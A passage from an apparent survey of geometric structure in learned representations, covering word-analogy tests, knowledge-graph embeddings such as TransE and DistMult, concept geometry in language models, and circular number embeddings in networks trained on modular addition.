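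In practice the program also excludes the three words in the question from its possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without this rule the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of cases, as if king − man + woman gave "king". In another 5% it was the added word ("woman"). Linzen concedes that a person would rule out these answers too, but they show that the arithmetic alone almost never lands closest to the expected word ("queen").

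Excluding the question words can produce right answers for the wrong reason. If "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king", almost any small step from "king" will find it once "king" is excluded. Linzen therefore tried methods that ignored part of the question. On vectors trained with a window of five words, the full method averaged 60% correct across categories. A method that ignored "man" and looked for the word closest to both "king" and "woman" averaged 31%. One that ignored both example words and returned the nearest neighbour of "king" averaged 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and taking the step in the opposite direction was still right 45% of the time.

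Linzen also reversed the questions. If a constant step leads from city to state, the same step backwards should lead from state to city just as well. For US cities, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%. This must be partly because each state has many cities, so the reversed question hardly has a single answer. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where each country has one. Across the 14 categories, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change for the method that just returns the nearest neighbour.

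None of this shows that the steps are inconsistent, only that the benchmark measures other things besides consistency. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the ingredients with a line of algebra. Write $b$ for "king", $b^*$ for "queen", $o_a$ for the step from "man" to "woman" and $o_b$ for the step from "king" to "queen". Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

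$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b.$$

The term $b\cdot b^*$ measures how similar "king" and "queen" are, and $o_a\cdot o_b$ measures whether the two steps point the same way. The last term is the same for every candidate answer. Across 40 relations, word similarity nearly always had the larger influence. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) likewise lists lower accuracy when the related words are less similar among the method's known problems.

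The algebra also corrects a natural guess about why the program returns "king". One might suppose that the step is too short to get away from it, but Fournier and colleagues found that steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one moves the point a long way, in a direction where there are no words, and "king" remains the closest. (This is hard to picture in two dimensions, where a large step would usually bring some other word closer.)

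Parallel steps alone don't show that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the step from France to Beijing. The steps between true pairs must also be more parallel than the steps between mismatched ones. Fournier and colleagues measured this with 50 shuffled versions of each relation. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true steps are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance.

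| Type of relation in word2vec | Mean cosine of true steps | Mean cosine of mismatched steps | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (noun and plural) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Derivation (adjective and its "un-" form) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| World knowledge (country and capital) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For world knowledge, most of the parallelism remains after the pairs are shuffled, so it comes mainly from the two regions and hardly from the pairing. The pairing matters much more for inflections. No type of relation comes close to a cosine of 1, which a single vector per relation would require. The ranking of the vector sets also depends on the test. On inflections, Numberbatch, which draws on an external store of knowledge as well as text, scored 36% on the standard test, against 69% for word2vec, but had a higher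 pairing consistency, at 0.92.

### When the steps should be parallel

Training never compares one pair of words with another, so the regularity needs explaining. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition for the same vector step to connect every pair of words in a relation. It measures how close two words are by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus the logarithm of how often they occur together. "King" must be as close to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", and as close to "man" as "queen" is to "woman". The four words must also lie in one plane, in a certain sense. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves a similar relationship with explicit error terms. Neither paper explains why ordinary text should come close to meeting such conditions.

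Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a reason. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. How much more often than chance two words meet is then a product with one factor per attribute:

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \prod_{k} f_k(\alpha_i^{k}, \alpha_j^{k}),$$

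where $\alpha_i^k$ is attribute $k$ of word $i$.

For example, let the factor for sex be 1.5 if two words match and 0.5 if they differ, and let the factor for royalty be 1.8 or 0.2. The ratios for four kinds of neighbouring word are then:

| Neighbouring word | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| royal, male | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| royal, female | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not royal, male | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
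| not royal, female | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Near a male word, "king" is three times as common as "queen" relative to chance, and "man" is three times as common as "woman", whether the neighbour is royal or not. Taking logarithms turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so the "king" column minus the "queen" column is (1.1, −1.1, 1.1, −1.1), and so is "man" minus "woman". Without the logarithm, "king" minus "queen" would be (1.8, −1.8, 0.2, −0.2), while "man" minus "woman" would be (0.2, −0.2, 1.8, −1.8). This explains an older observation that analogies work better with vectors made from PMI than from the plain ratios.

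In this model, the PMI matrix has one useful eigenvector per attribute, and a word's coordinate along it depends only on whether the word has that attribute. An embedding with at least as many dimensions as attributes therefore solves every analogy exactly. A smaller embedding omits the attributes with the weakest effect on word counts, so some relations appear only as the embedding grows. The matrix of plain ratios also has eigenvectors for combinations such as "royal and female", which disrupt the parallelism when a larger embedding includes them.

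Korchinski and colleagues tested this result by simulating a language with 12 attributes, keeping a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, and adding noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well. Random errors in the counts mostly cancel out because each attribute affects the counts of the whole vocabulary. However, noise has its own eigenvectors, and an embedding with enough dimensions includes them and performs worse.

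The same reasoning explains why analogies survived when earlier researchers removed every direct co-occurrence of pairs like "king" and "queen" from the training text. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table and also found very little loss. Those entries are a tiny part of the table. "King" and "queen" end up on opposite sides because of how often each occurs with thousands of other words, such as "his" and "her", and the deletions didn't change those counts. The same reasoning also implies that the exact condition from 2018 is stricter than necessary for a small embedding, which doesn't reproduce individual entries anyway.

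This only partly answers Linzen. In the idealised language, king − man + woman gives exactly the vector for "queen", so no words need to be excluded. With real vectors, the arithmetic returned one of the question's own words 98% of the time, so real text must differ considerably from the model. Random noise does little harm, so the differences are probably systematic. Korchinski and colleagues mention two candidates: words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. The model also fits some relations better than others. Making a noun plural changes little more than one attribute, but it's hard to name the attribute that turns "dog" into "bark" and "cow" into "moo". That would fit the pairing consistency scores, which are much higher for inflections than for world knowledge.

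### Facts as additions: TransE

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each made up of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Hinton's 104 family facts were a small knowledge graph. Freebase, a large public one, held millions of entities and billions of facts. Such databases always have gaps, so the usual task is link prediction, which means ranking all entities as possible tails for a given head and relation, or as possible heads for a given relation and tail.

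TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each entity a vector and each relation a vector of the same length, and trains them so that head plus relation is close to tail. The score of a fact is

$$-\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert^2,$$

which is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. For instance, let Paris be at (1, 3), Rome at (2, 0), France at (4, 4) and Italy at (5, 2), with (3, 1) as the vector for "capital of". Paris plus the relation is (4, 4), exactly France. Rome plus the relation is (5, 1), which is 1 away from Italy and 3.2 away from France, so Italy ranks first although the match isn't perfect.

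A database lists only true facts, so training creates false ones by replacing the head or tail with a random entity. Whenever a true fact fails to outscore a false one by a set margin, gradient descent adjusts the vectors. Unlike word2vec, TransE includes the addition in its training objective, so finding a constant offset for each relation in a trained model is expected. The open question is how many relations fit this constraint.

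TransE suits relations with a single answer. If "has city" links France to both Paris and Lyon, then France plus "has city" should be close to both, which pulls the embeddings of Paris and Lyon together. Symmetric relations cause a worse problem. If Christopher plus "spouse" is Penelope and Penelope plus "spouse" is Christopher, then the "spouse" vector must be zero, and the couple have identical embeddings. Adding a third dimension fixed the same problem in Paccanaro and Hinton's model, but no number of extra dimensions fixes it in TransE.

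### DistMult and the mining of rules

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2015), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, replaced the addition with a multiplication. In their model, DistMult, the score is

$$\sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k,$$

so each number in the relation vector sets how much agreement between head and tail on that coordinate counts. They compared it with TransE on a part of Freebase that has 14,951 entities and 592,213 facts. DistMult placed the right entity among its top ten 57.7% of the time, and their version of TransE 53.9%. The most complicated model they tried came last, with 41.4%. On a slightly smaller version with only the frequent relations, the gap was widest where TransE should struggle. When one head had many tails, TransE had the tail in question in its top ten 17% of the time and DistMult 47%. With single-answer relations the figures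 were 69% and 74%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether vectors learned from text made better starting values for the entity vectors, which they passed through a squashing function. With random starting values, the top-ten rate on the frequent relations was 63.3%. It rose to 73.2% when they started from vectors that word2vec had learned for whole entity names, but fell to 52.5% when they started from the average of the vectors for the separate words in each name. Most entities in this database are people, places, organisations and films, and the words in a film's title may reveal little about the film.

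Yang and colleagues then asked whether the relation vectors contained logical rules, such as the rule that a person born in a city has the nationality of the country that city is in. In TransE, following one relation and then another means adding their vectors. If $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}_1$ is close to $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{r}_2$ is close to $\mathbf{c}$, then $\mathbf{a}+(\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_2)$ is close to $\mathbf{c}$. If the sum of "born in city" and "city in country" lies near the vector for "nationality", that suggests the rule. For DistMult, they multiplied the two relation vectors coordinate by coordinate. Justifying this step requires extra assumptions, which they admit their trained vectors may not meet.

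The search covered 60,020 chains of two relations and more than 2 million chains of three, after excluding chains whose types could not fit together (a person can't be the capital of anything). Searching the short chains took two minutes, while AMIE, a leading program that searched the facts directly, took nine. DistMult's rules also predicted unseen facts more accurately than AMIE's. One rule that AMIE missed predicts a television programme's language from the official language of its country of origin. TransE's addition worked less well than DistMult's multiplication.

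This is fairly good evidence that the relation vectors carry information about how relations combine, and it didn't depend on looking at a plot. But Yang and colleagues used the vectors only to generate candidate rules. They then ranked the rules by how often each one held among the known facts, so the accuracy of the top rules comes partly from this counting. Some of the rules are also only tendencies, such as one that infers a film's language from the language of a friend of one of its actors.

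DistMult's algebra shows more directly how a model can predict links well without representing what a relation means. Swapping head and tail leaves the score unchanged, because $h_k r_k t_k = t_k r_k h_k$, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is the capital of Paris" always get the same score. This does little harm in link prediction, since countries and cities are rarely plausible answers for the same blank, but for "parent of" the model cannot distinguish parents from children. DistMult also ignores the order of relations in a chain. A mother's brother is an uncle and a brother's mother is a mother, but multiplying the two relation vectors gives the same result in either order, as does adding them in TransE. Full matrices, such as Paccanaro and Hinton's, can distinguish the two orders. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model with full matrices did better than DistMult on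 the most reliable three-step rules, where one would expect order to matter more.

In *What Is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021), Michael Douglas and colleagues tested the link between prediction and rules. They distinguish rule learning from two simpler ways to get a good score. A model can use which entities are connected, ignoring the type of relation, or it can use frequencies, such as the most common answers for a relation, ignoring the connections. On artificial graphs, embedding models could learn rules, but they did so less well as the graphs included more facts that followed no rule. A model could therefore get a high score on a real database through any mixture of the three.

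Similarly, entity vectors don't reliably group entities by type, such as scientists or cities, though people often assume they do. *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, also from 2021, by Nitisha Jain and colleagues, found that the vectors represented types well for only a small subset of entities, which varied with the data set. Ranking the right answer highly requires only local differences in score, so it doesn't force the vectors into clearly separated classes.

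### Matching arrangements instead of directions

The analogy test and TransE both use one direction per relation. But two domains could correspond without sharing any direction, just as two maps of a town still match when one is rotated. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, tests for this by measuring the distances between items within each domain, not across domains, and checking whether the two sets of distances follow the same pattern.

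Cowley and colleagues, whose comparison of water words with Celsius temperatures was described at the end of the last section, applied RSA to steps between concepts rather than to the concepts themselves. To get a vector for each concept in the language model Gemma 2, they averaged the model's activations over texts that mention the concept, such as snow, and subtracted the average over similar texts that don't, using 72 prompts for each concept. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

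They next arranged the 18 water words on three ladders from cold to hot. One ran from ice through slush and puddle to steam, another from hail and snow through rain to steam, and the third from icy water to boiling water. They compared only the 49 differences between words on the same ladder, which they call moves. Each move has a numerical counterpart. Within each domain, they computed the 1,176 cosine distances between pairs of moves and ranked them, then correlated the two rankings. If the step from icy to boiling water is more like the step from cold to hot water than like the step from cool to warm water, the same should hold for the matching numbers.

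They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with the temperatures shuffled among the water words, and 95% of the shuffles gave a correlation below 0.41, compared with 0.62 for the unshuffled temperatures. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31 rather than zero because two moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar, and the same moves share endpoints in both domains. Comparing 0.62 with zero would therefore considerably overstate the relationship. The result was almost the same in Fahrenheit and at all nine layers tested, and the pattern also appeared in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3.

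The analogy test would detect no relation here, because matching moves are almost at right angles to each other. Even within the numbers, moves from colder to warmer had an average cosine of only 0.24. No single "warmer" vector works for every temperature, probably because the temperatures lie along a curve, where the direction of "warmer" keeps changing.

Searching for shared features would not have revealed the correspondence either. Cowley and colleagues ran the same texts through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list, and took the 20 strongest features of each concept. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none in common. When a word and its temperature did share a feature, it was generic, such as the one for winter weather and clothing that ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared with their temperatures.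 On average, matching concepts overlapped barely more than mismatched ones (0.016 against 0.012, on a scale where 1 means identical sets).

The result has some weaknesses. Adding one of the Celsius vectors to the model's activations should make it mention that temperature, but at the layer used for the main figures, only 40% of the vectors passed a modest threshold for this effect. Leaving out the weakest vectors didn't change the finding, however. The shuffling test shows only that some correspondence exists. A rough division into cold, mild and hot might be enough to pass it, even if the individual degrees didn't align. Nobody has shown that the model uses the arrangement. Cowley and colleagues suggest that it lets the model compare distant domains through a simple mapping, but they say that the causal question is open. The two domains might also resemble each other simply because boiling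 water and 100 °C appear near similar words in text, since much of word2vec's structure comes from word counts.

They then tested three familiar metaphors, again using only literal texts. In "argument is war", "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede", and the texts for "attack" described armed assaults. The other two were "importance is size", where "microscopic" corresponds to "trivial" and "colossal" to "momentous", and "ideas are food", where "digest" corresponds to "comprehend". In Gemma 2, all three did better than their shuffled versions at all four layers tested.

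The evidence for the three metaphors was not equally strong. "Argument is war" remained significant at every layer after the weakest 30% of its word pairs were removed, and "importance is size" did so after 20% were removed. "Ideas are food" lost significance at one layer when just one pair, "swallow" and "accept", was removed, and in OLMo it was significant at only two of the four layers even with all its pairs included. The first two findings are credible, but "ideas are food" needs more word pairs before anyone relies on it.

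The test with professions mostly failed. Medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching each had six matching roles, so that doctor, patient and clinic lined up with lawyer, client and law firm. Of the ten pairs of professions, only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching beat chance. The correlations were high, such as 0.84 for medicine and law, but shuffling the roles for that pair gave at least as high a figure 15% of the time. Six roles allow only 720 different shuffles and 15 moves between roles, so the test had little power. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too close together, with so many other similarities that the roles don't stand out.

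The paper's supplementary figures support this. The step from doctor to patient pointed in roughly the same direction as the step from lawyer to client. Matching steps in different professions had an average cosine of 0.36, against 0.23 for the best of the metaphors, and on this measure all ten pairs of professions scored above chance. So although the professions fail the test of arrangement, they pass the older test of direction, which the water words and temperatures would fail.

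## Number circles in networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. This is written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). For any modulus, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the modulus. Small networks trained on this task often arrange their number embeddings in circles. The task is simple enough for researchers to follow those circles through the later layers to the answer, which Hinton did not do for the family trees.

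In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues had already found orderly number embeddings in networks trained to add or multiply. Those networks received numbers in binary, so numbers that shared digits had related embeddings even before training. The modular addition experiments used one-hot codes, which don't build in any such relation.

### Accuracy that arrives late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, combines attention, which carries information from one position in the input to another, with neurons that process each position separately. This one was tiny by comparison with language models. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it gave a score to each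 of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon memorised the training pairs and answered them all correctly, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported such delayed rises in 2022 and named them grokking. The network couldn't have answered unseen pairs from memory, so by the end it must have been doing something else.

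### How a circle adds

Each number $a$ sits on a circle at the angle $wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$. Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. On an ordinary clock, $p$ is 12, $k$ is 1 and each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same point as 30°, the position of 1. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, adding the angles requires no separate step to compute the remainder.

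A network works with coordinates, not angles. The embedding of $a$ on this circle is $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, and two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 10 at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1), the first line gives 0.87 and the second 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, as it should be.

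To score a candidate answer $c$, the network can use a third identity:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate. Since $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed for each candidate, an ordinary layer can do this step with them as weights.

When one circle holds many numbers, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.998. Adding circles with different frequencies widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the numbers 0 and 1 are about 45° apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours total about −2 each.

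### From the embeddings to the whole algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits the way the embeddings vary from number to number into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable strength. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them, but the sixth contributed little to the answer.

Next they looked at the weights that connect the network's 512 neurons to the 113 scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of these weights. Along each direction, the activity of the neurons followed $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. The neurons had therefore already computed the position of the sum on each circle. 433 of the neurons also closely followed a formula containing products such as $\cos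 wa\,\cos wb$ at a single frequency, and the first two identities require such products.

A good fit could still describe something the network doesn't rely on, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs.

| Change to the network | Error afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
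| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

For comparison, giving every answer the same probability produces an error of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also significantly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. The error was already close to zero before the improvements in the middle rows, so they matter only as a sign that the discarded parts were contributing noise. The last row is the most important because it shows that the network uses the sines and cosines of $a+b$ to produce its answer. The table shows less about how the network gets from two separate circles to those sines and cosines, and later researchers disagreed about that step.

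Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to study how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them hardly affected performance on the training pairs, which is consistent with memorisation. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, although test performance had not yet improved. The network was developing the circular method while it still held the memorised answers. Test error fell suddenly only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, while weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton also used, removed the memorised answers. The embeddings' concentration on a few frequencies also rose sharply only in this phase.

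The frequencies a network learns depend partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which, roughly, the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage and training amplifies those.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers that differed only in their attention. One used ordinary attention, which can weight its inputs differently for each pair of numbers, and the other used constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Both learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and had circular embeddings, so someone who inspected only the embeddings would have concluded that the two models worked the same way.

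Zhong and colleagues call the method that uses trigonometric identities the "clock". It must multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another, but constant attention can only add or average the two embeddings. They found that the second network used the average, in a method they named the "pizza".

The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is inside the circle:

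$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07). Its direction is 15°, half the 30° angle of their sum, 1. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is in the same direction but farther from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network needs to work out which line the midpoint is on and ignore which side of the centre it is on. The points near each line form two opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

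Absolute values remove the difference between the two sides. Writing the midpoint as $(x, y)$, one can compute

$$\alpha = |x|-|y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2},$$

which roughly doubles the angle, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For 10 and 3 this gives (0.18, 0.09), at an angle of 27°. The nearest number on the clock face is 1, at 30°. Absolute values are easy for neurons of the usual type, called ReLU, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones: two of them with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. The circuits that Zhong and colleagues saw in trained networks were more complicated than this two-line version but worked on the same principle.

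The pizza method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8, 10 and 0 modulo 12. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers are still close to the centre, where a small error changes the answer. Zhong and colleagues could measure the effects of this weakness.

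| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines the inputs | multiplies coordinates | averages, then takes absolute values |
| Score for answer $c$ | $\cos w(a+b-c)$ | $\lvert\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\rvert\,\cos w(a+b-c)$ |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetricity compares the small change to $a$'s embedding that would raise a score fastest with the corresponding change to $b$'s. If the score depends only on the average of the two embeddings, the two changes are identical. In the clock, the effect of changing $a$'s embedding depends on the coordinates of $b$'s and vice versa, so the two changes usually differ.

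Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. In the pizza algorithm, the extra factor in the score depends on this difference, so fixing the difference removes most of the variation.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time by keeping only two principal components. With one circle, the pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network answered every question correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

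For one isolated circle, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75.4%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have accepted 75.4% as decent support for the clock.

The pizza network's embeddings contained three more circles, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the first three were close together. These circles could have compensated for the weaknesses of the first three, but on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy and played no significant part in the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they were useful early in training and that weight decay then removed most of their influence but left them visible in the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues' finished network similarly made little use of its sixth frequency.

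Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which method a network learns. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned method switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Many networks had no circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test of circularity. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve and also reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

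### Are they really two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of one strategy. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if the modulus is 91, or 7 × 13, an answer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer, until several together leave one candidate. When a frequency doesn't divide the modulus, its group of candidates has no sharp boundary, so McCracken and colleagues call the strategy approximate. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth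 in clock, pizza and plain networks.

This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because two programs can follow the same strategy with different steps. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute their features very differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025) and deny the difference between clock and pizza networks. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks, sorted the neurons by frequency, recorded the total input to each neuron for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and applied PCA to one frequency group from each network. A true clock should have produced a circle, with all pairs that share a sum at the same point. In both networks the points filled a disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle, and two components held more than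 99% of the variance. The clock network therefore appeared to be using the pizza algorithm.

They also prove a theorem about networks in which each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves are aligned, the neurons of one frequency must form a disc. If not, they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. But a sum of two separate waves contains no products of $a$ and $b$, so the theorem excludes the clock by assumption, and the case against the clock depends on the measurements. In a study of 703 trained networks, neurons usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were at nearly the same place on the circle, whichever kind of attention the network had. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, networks with the two kinds of attention were 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that received the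 two embeddings side by side.

However, their appendix contains evidence that a difference remains. On the same measure applied to gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of attention were 0.78 apart, which they call a very strong difference. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two metrics classified every network correctly, but gradient symmetricity clearly distinguished the groups. A few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum $a+b$, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication.

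The December paper makes a good case that the best-known clock network is not a pure clock, and that the first layer of neurons does mostly the same thing in both designs. But its figures don't fully support its claim that the two designs implement the same algorithm. Networks that mix the two designs in varying proportions would fit both papers' results.

The embeddings alone can't settle this dispute, because the clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circle. Language models also have circles for months and weekdays, but those circles may not show how the models compute their answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced Llama's answers about months and hours to shared neurons with periods such as 10.

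### Rings, grids and rankings

Modular addition has a circular structure, so a circle is the natural shape for its embeddings. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested whether other tasks produce other shapes. They trained one-layer transformers on three families of problems and plotted the principal components of the embeddings.

The first family consisted of six modular operations, including subtraction and multiplication. All six gave circles, but for multiplication the predicted order around the circle is unfamiliar. With modulus 7, for example, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If the numbers are in this order on the circle, multiplying two of them means adding their positions, counted in steps from 1. The number 2 is two steps from 1 and 6 is three steps, so their product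 is five steps away, at 5 (12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7). An analyst who expected 1, 2, 3 around the circle could mistake this order for disorder.

In the second family, the network received two points of a graph and had to give the length of the shortest path between them. The graphs were a path and a ring of 64 points each, a 7 × 7 grid, a cylinder, a three-dimensional grid and a seven-dimensional hypercube. Hwang and Park trained on 80% of the pairs, and the embeddings recovered the layout of the graph even though the training data contained only pairs of points and their distances.

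The third family gave the network even less information. Each input was a pair of people and a relation such as "older than" or "taller than", and the network had to predict whether the relation held. It was trained on only 20% of the comparisons and was never given anyone's age or height. Its embeddings still reflected the hidden rankings, much as those in Hinton's network had reflected generations.

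### Generalisation before the tidy shape

Hwang and Park describe three stages of training. The network first memorises its examples. It then learns the symmetries of the task, and test accuracy reaches 100% during this stage. The embeddings settle into a clean, low-dimensional shape only in the third stage.

Hwang and Park use "symmetries" to mean rules that connect different questions. For addition, these are $a+b=b+a$ and $(a+b)+c=a+(b+c)$. For graph distances, if one point is on a shortest path between two others, the two shorter distances must add up to the longer one. For comparisons, anyone older than Beth is also older than everyone younger than Beth. They measured how far a network's predictions broke these rules, for instance by comparing its probabilities for 3 + 5 with those for 5 + 3.

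Each task had 20 independent runs. A run reliably reached perfect test accuracy once its violations fell below a level that varied between tasks, and runs above that level had not reached it, though the boundary was not perfectly sharp. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a network that answers every sum correctly must give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3.

Their interventions are therefore more informative. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetries made networks generalise sooner on all three families of tasks. Penalties that favoured compact embeddings also helped, but less. This fits the view that the shape is mostly a consequence of generalisation. The comparison may not be fair, though, because the symmetry penalty can in effect supply answers missing from the training data, which a penalty on the shape of the embeddings does not do. For example, if the data contain 3 +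 5 but not 5 + 3, tying the two together gives the network the answer to 5 + 3.

Hwang and Park attribute the final tidying mainly to weight decay, which favours simpler solutions among those that already obey the symmetries. A two-layer network trained on 80% of the sums generalised perfectly without weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without it or a similar form of regularisation. The two results may be compatible, because Nanda and colleagues trained on only 30% of the sums and also found that the delay before generalisation disappears with enough data.

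The symmetries can't explain the circle by themselves, either, because a complete table of all 12,769 sums obeys every rule of addition without any geometry. Hwang and Park's proof that the embeddings must form a closed curve assumes that the numbers lie on a one-dimensional continuous shape with the same rules, and that assumption depends on the pressure towards simple solutions.

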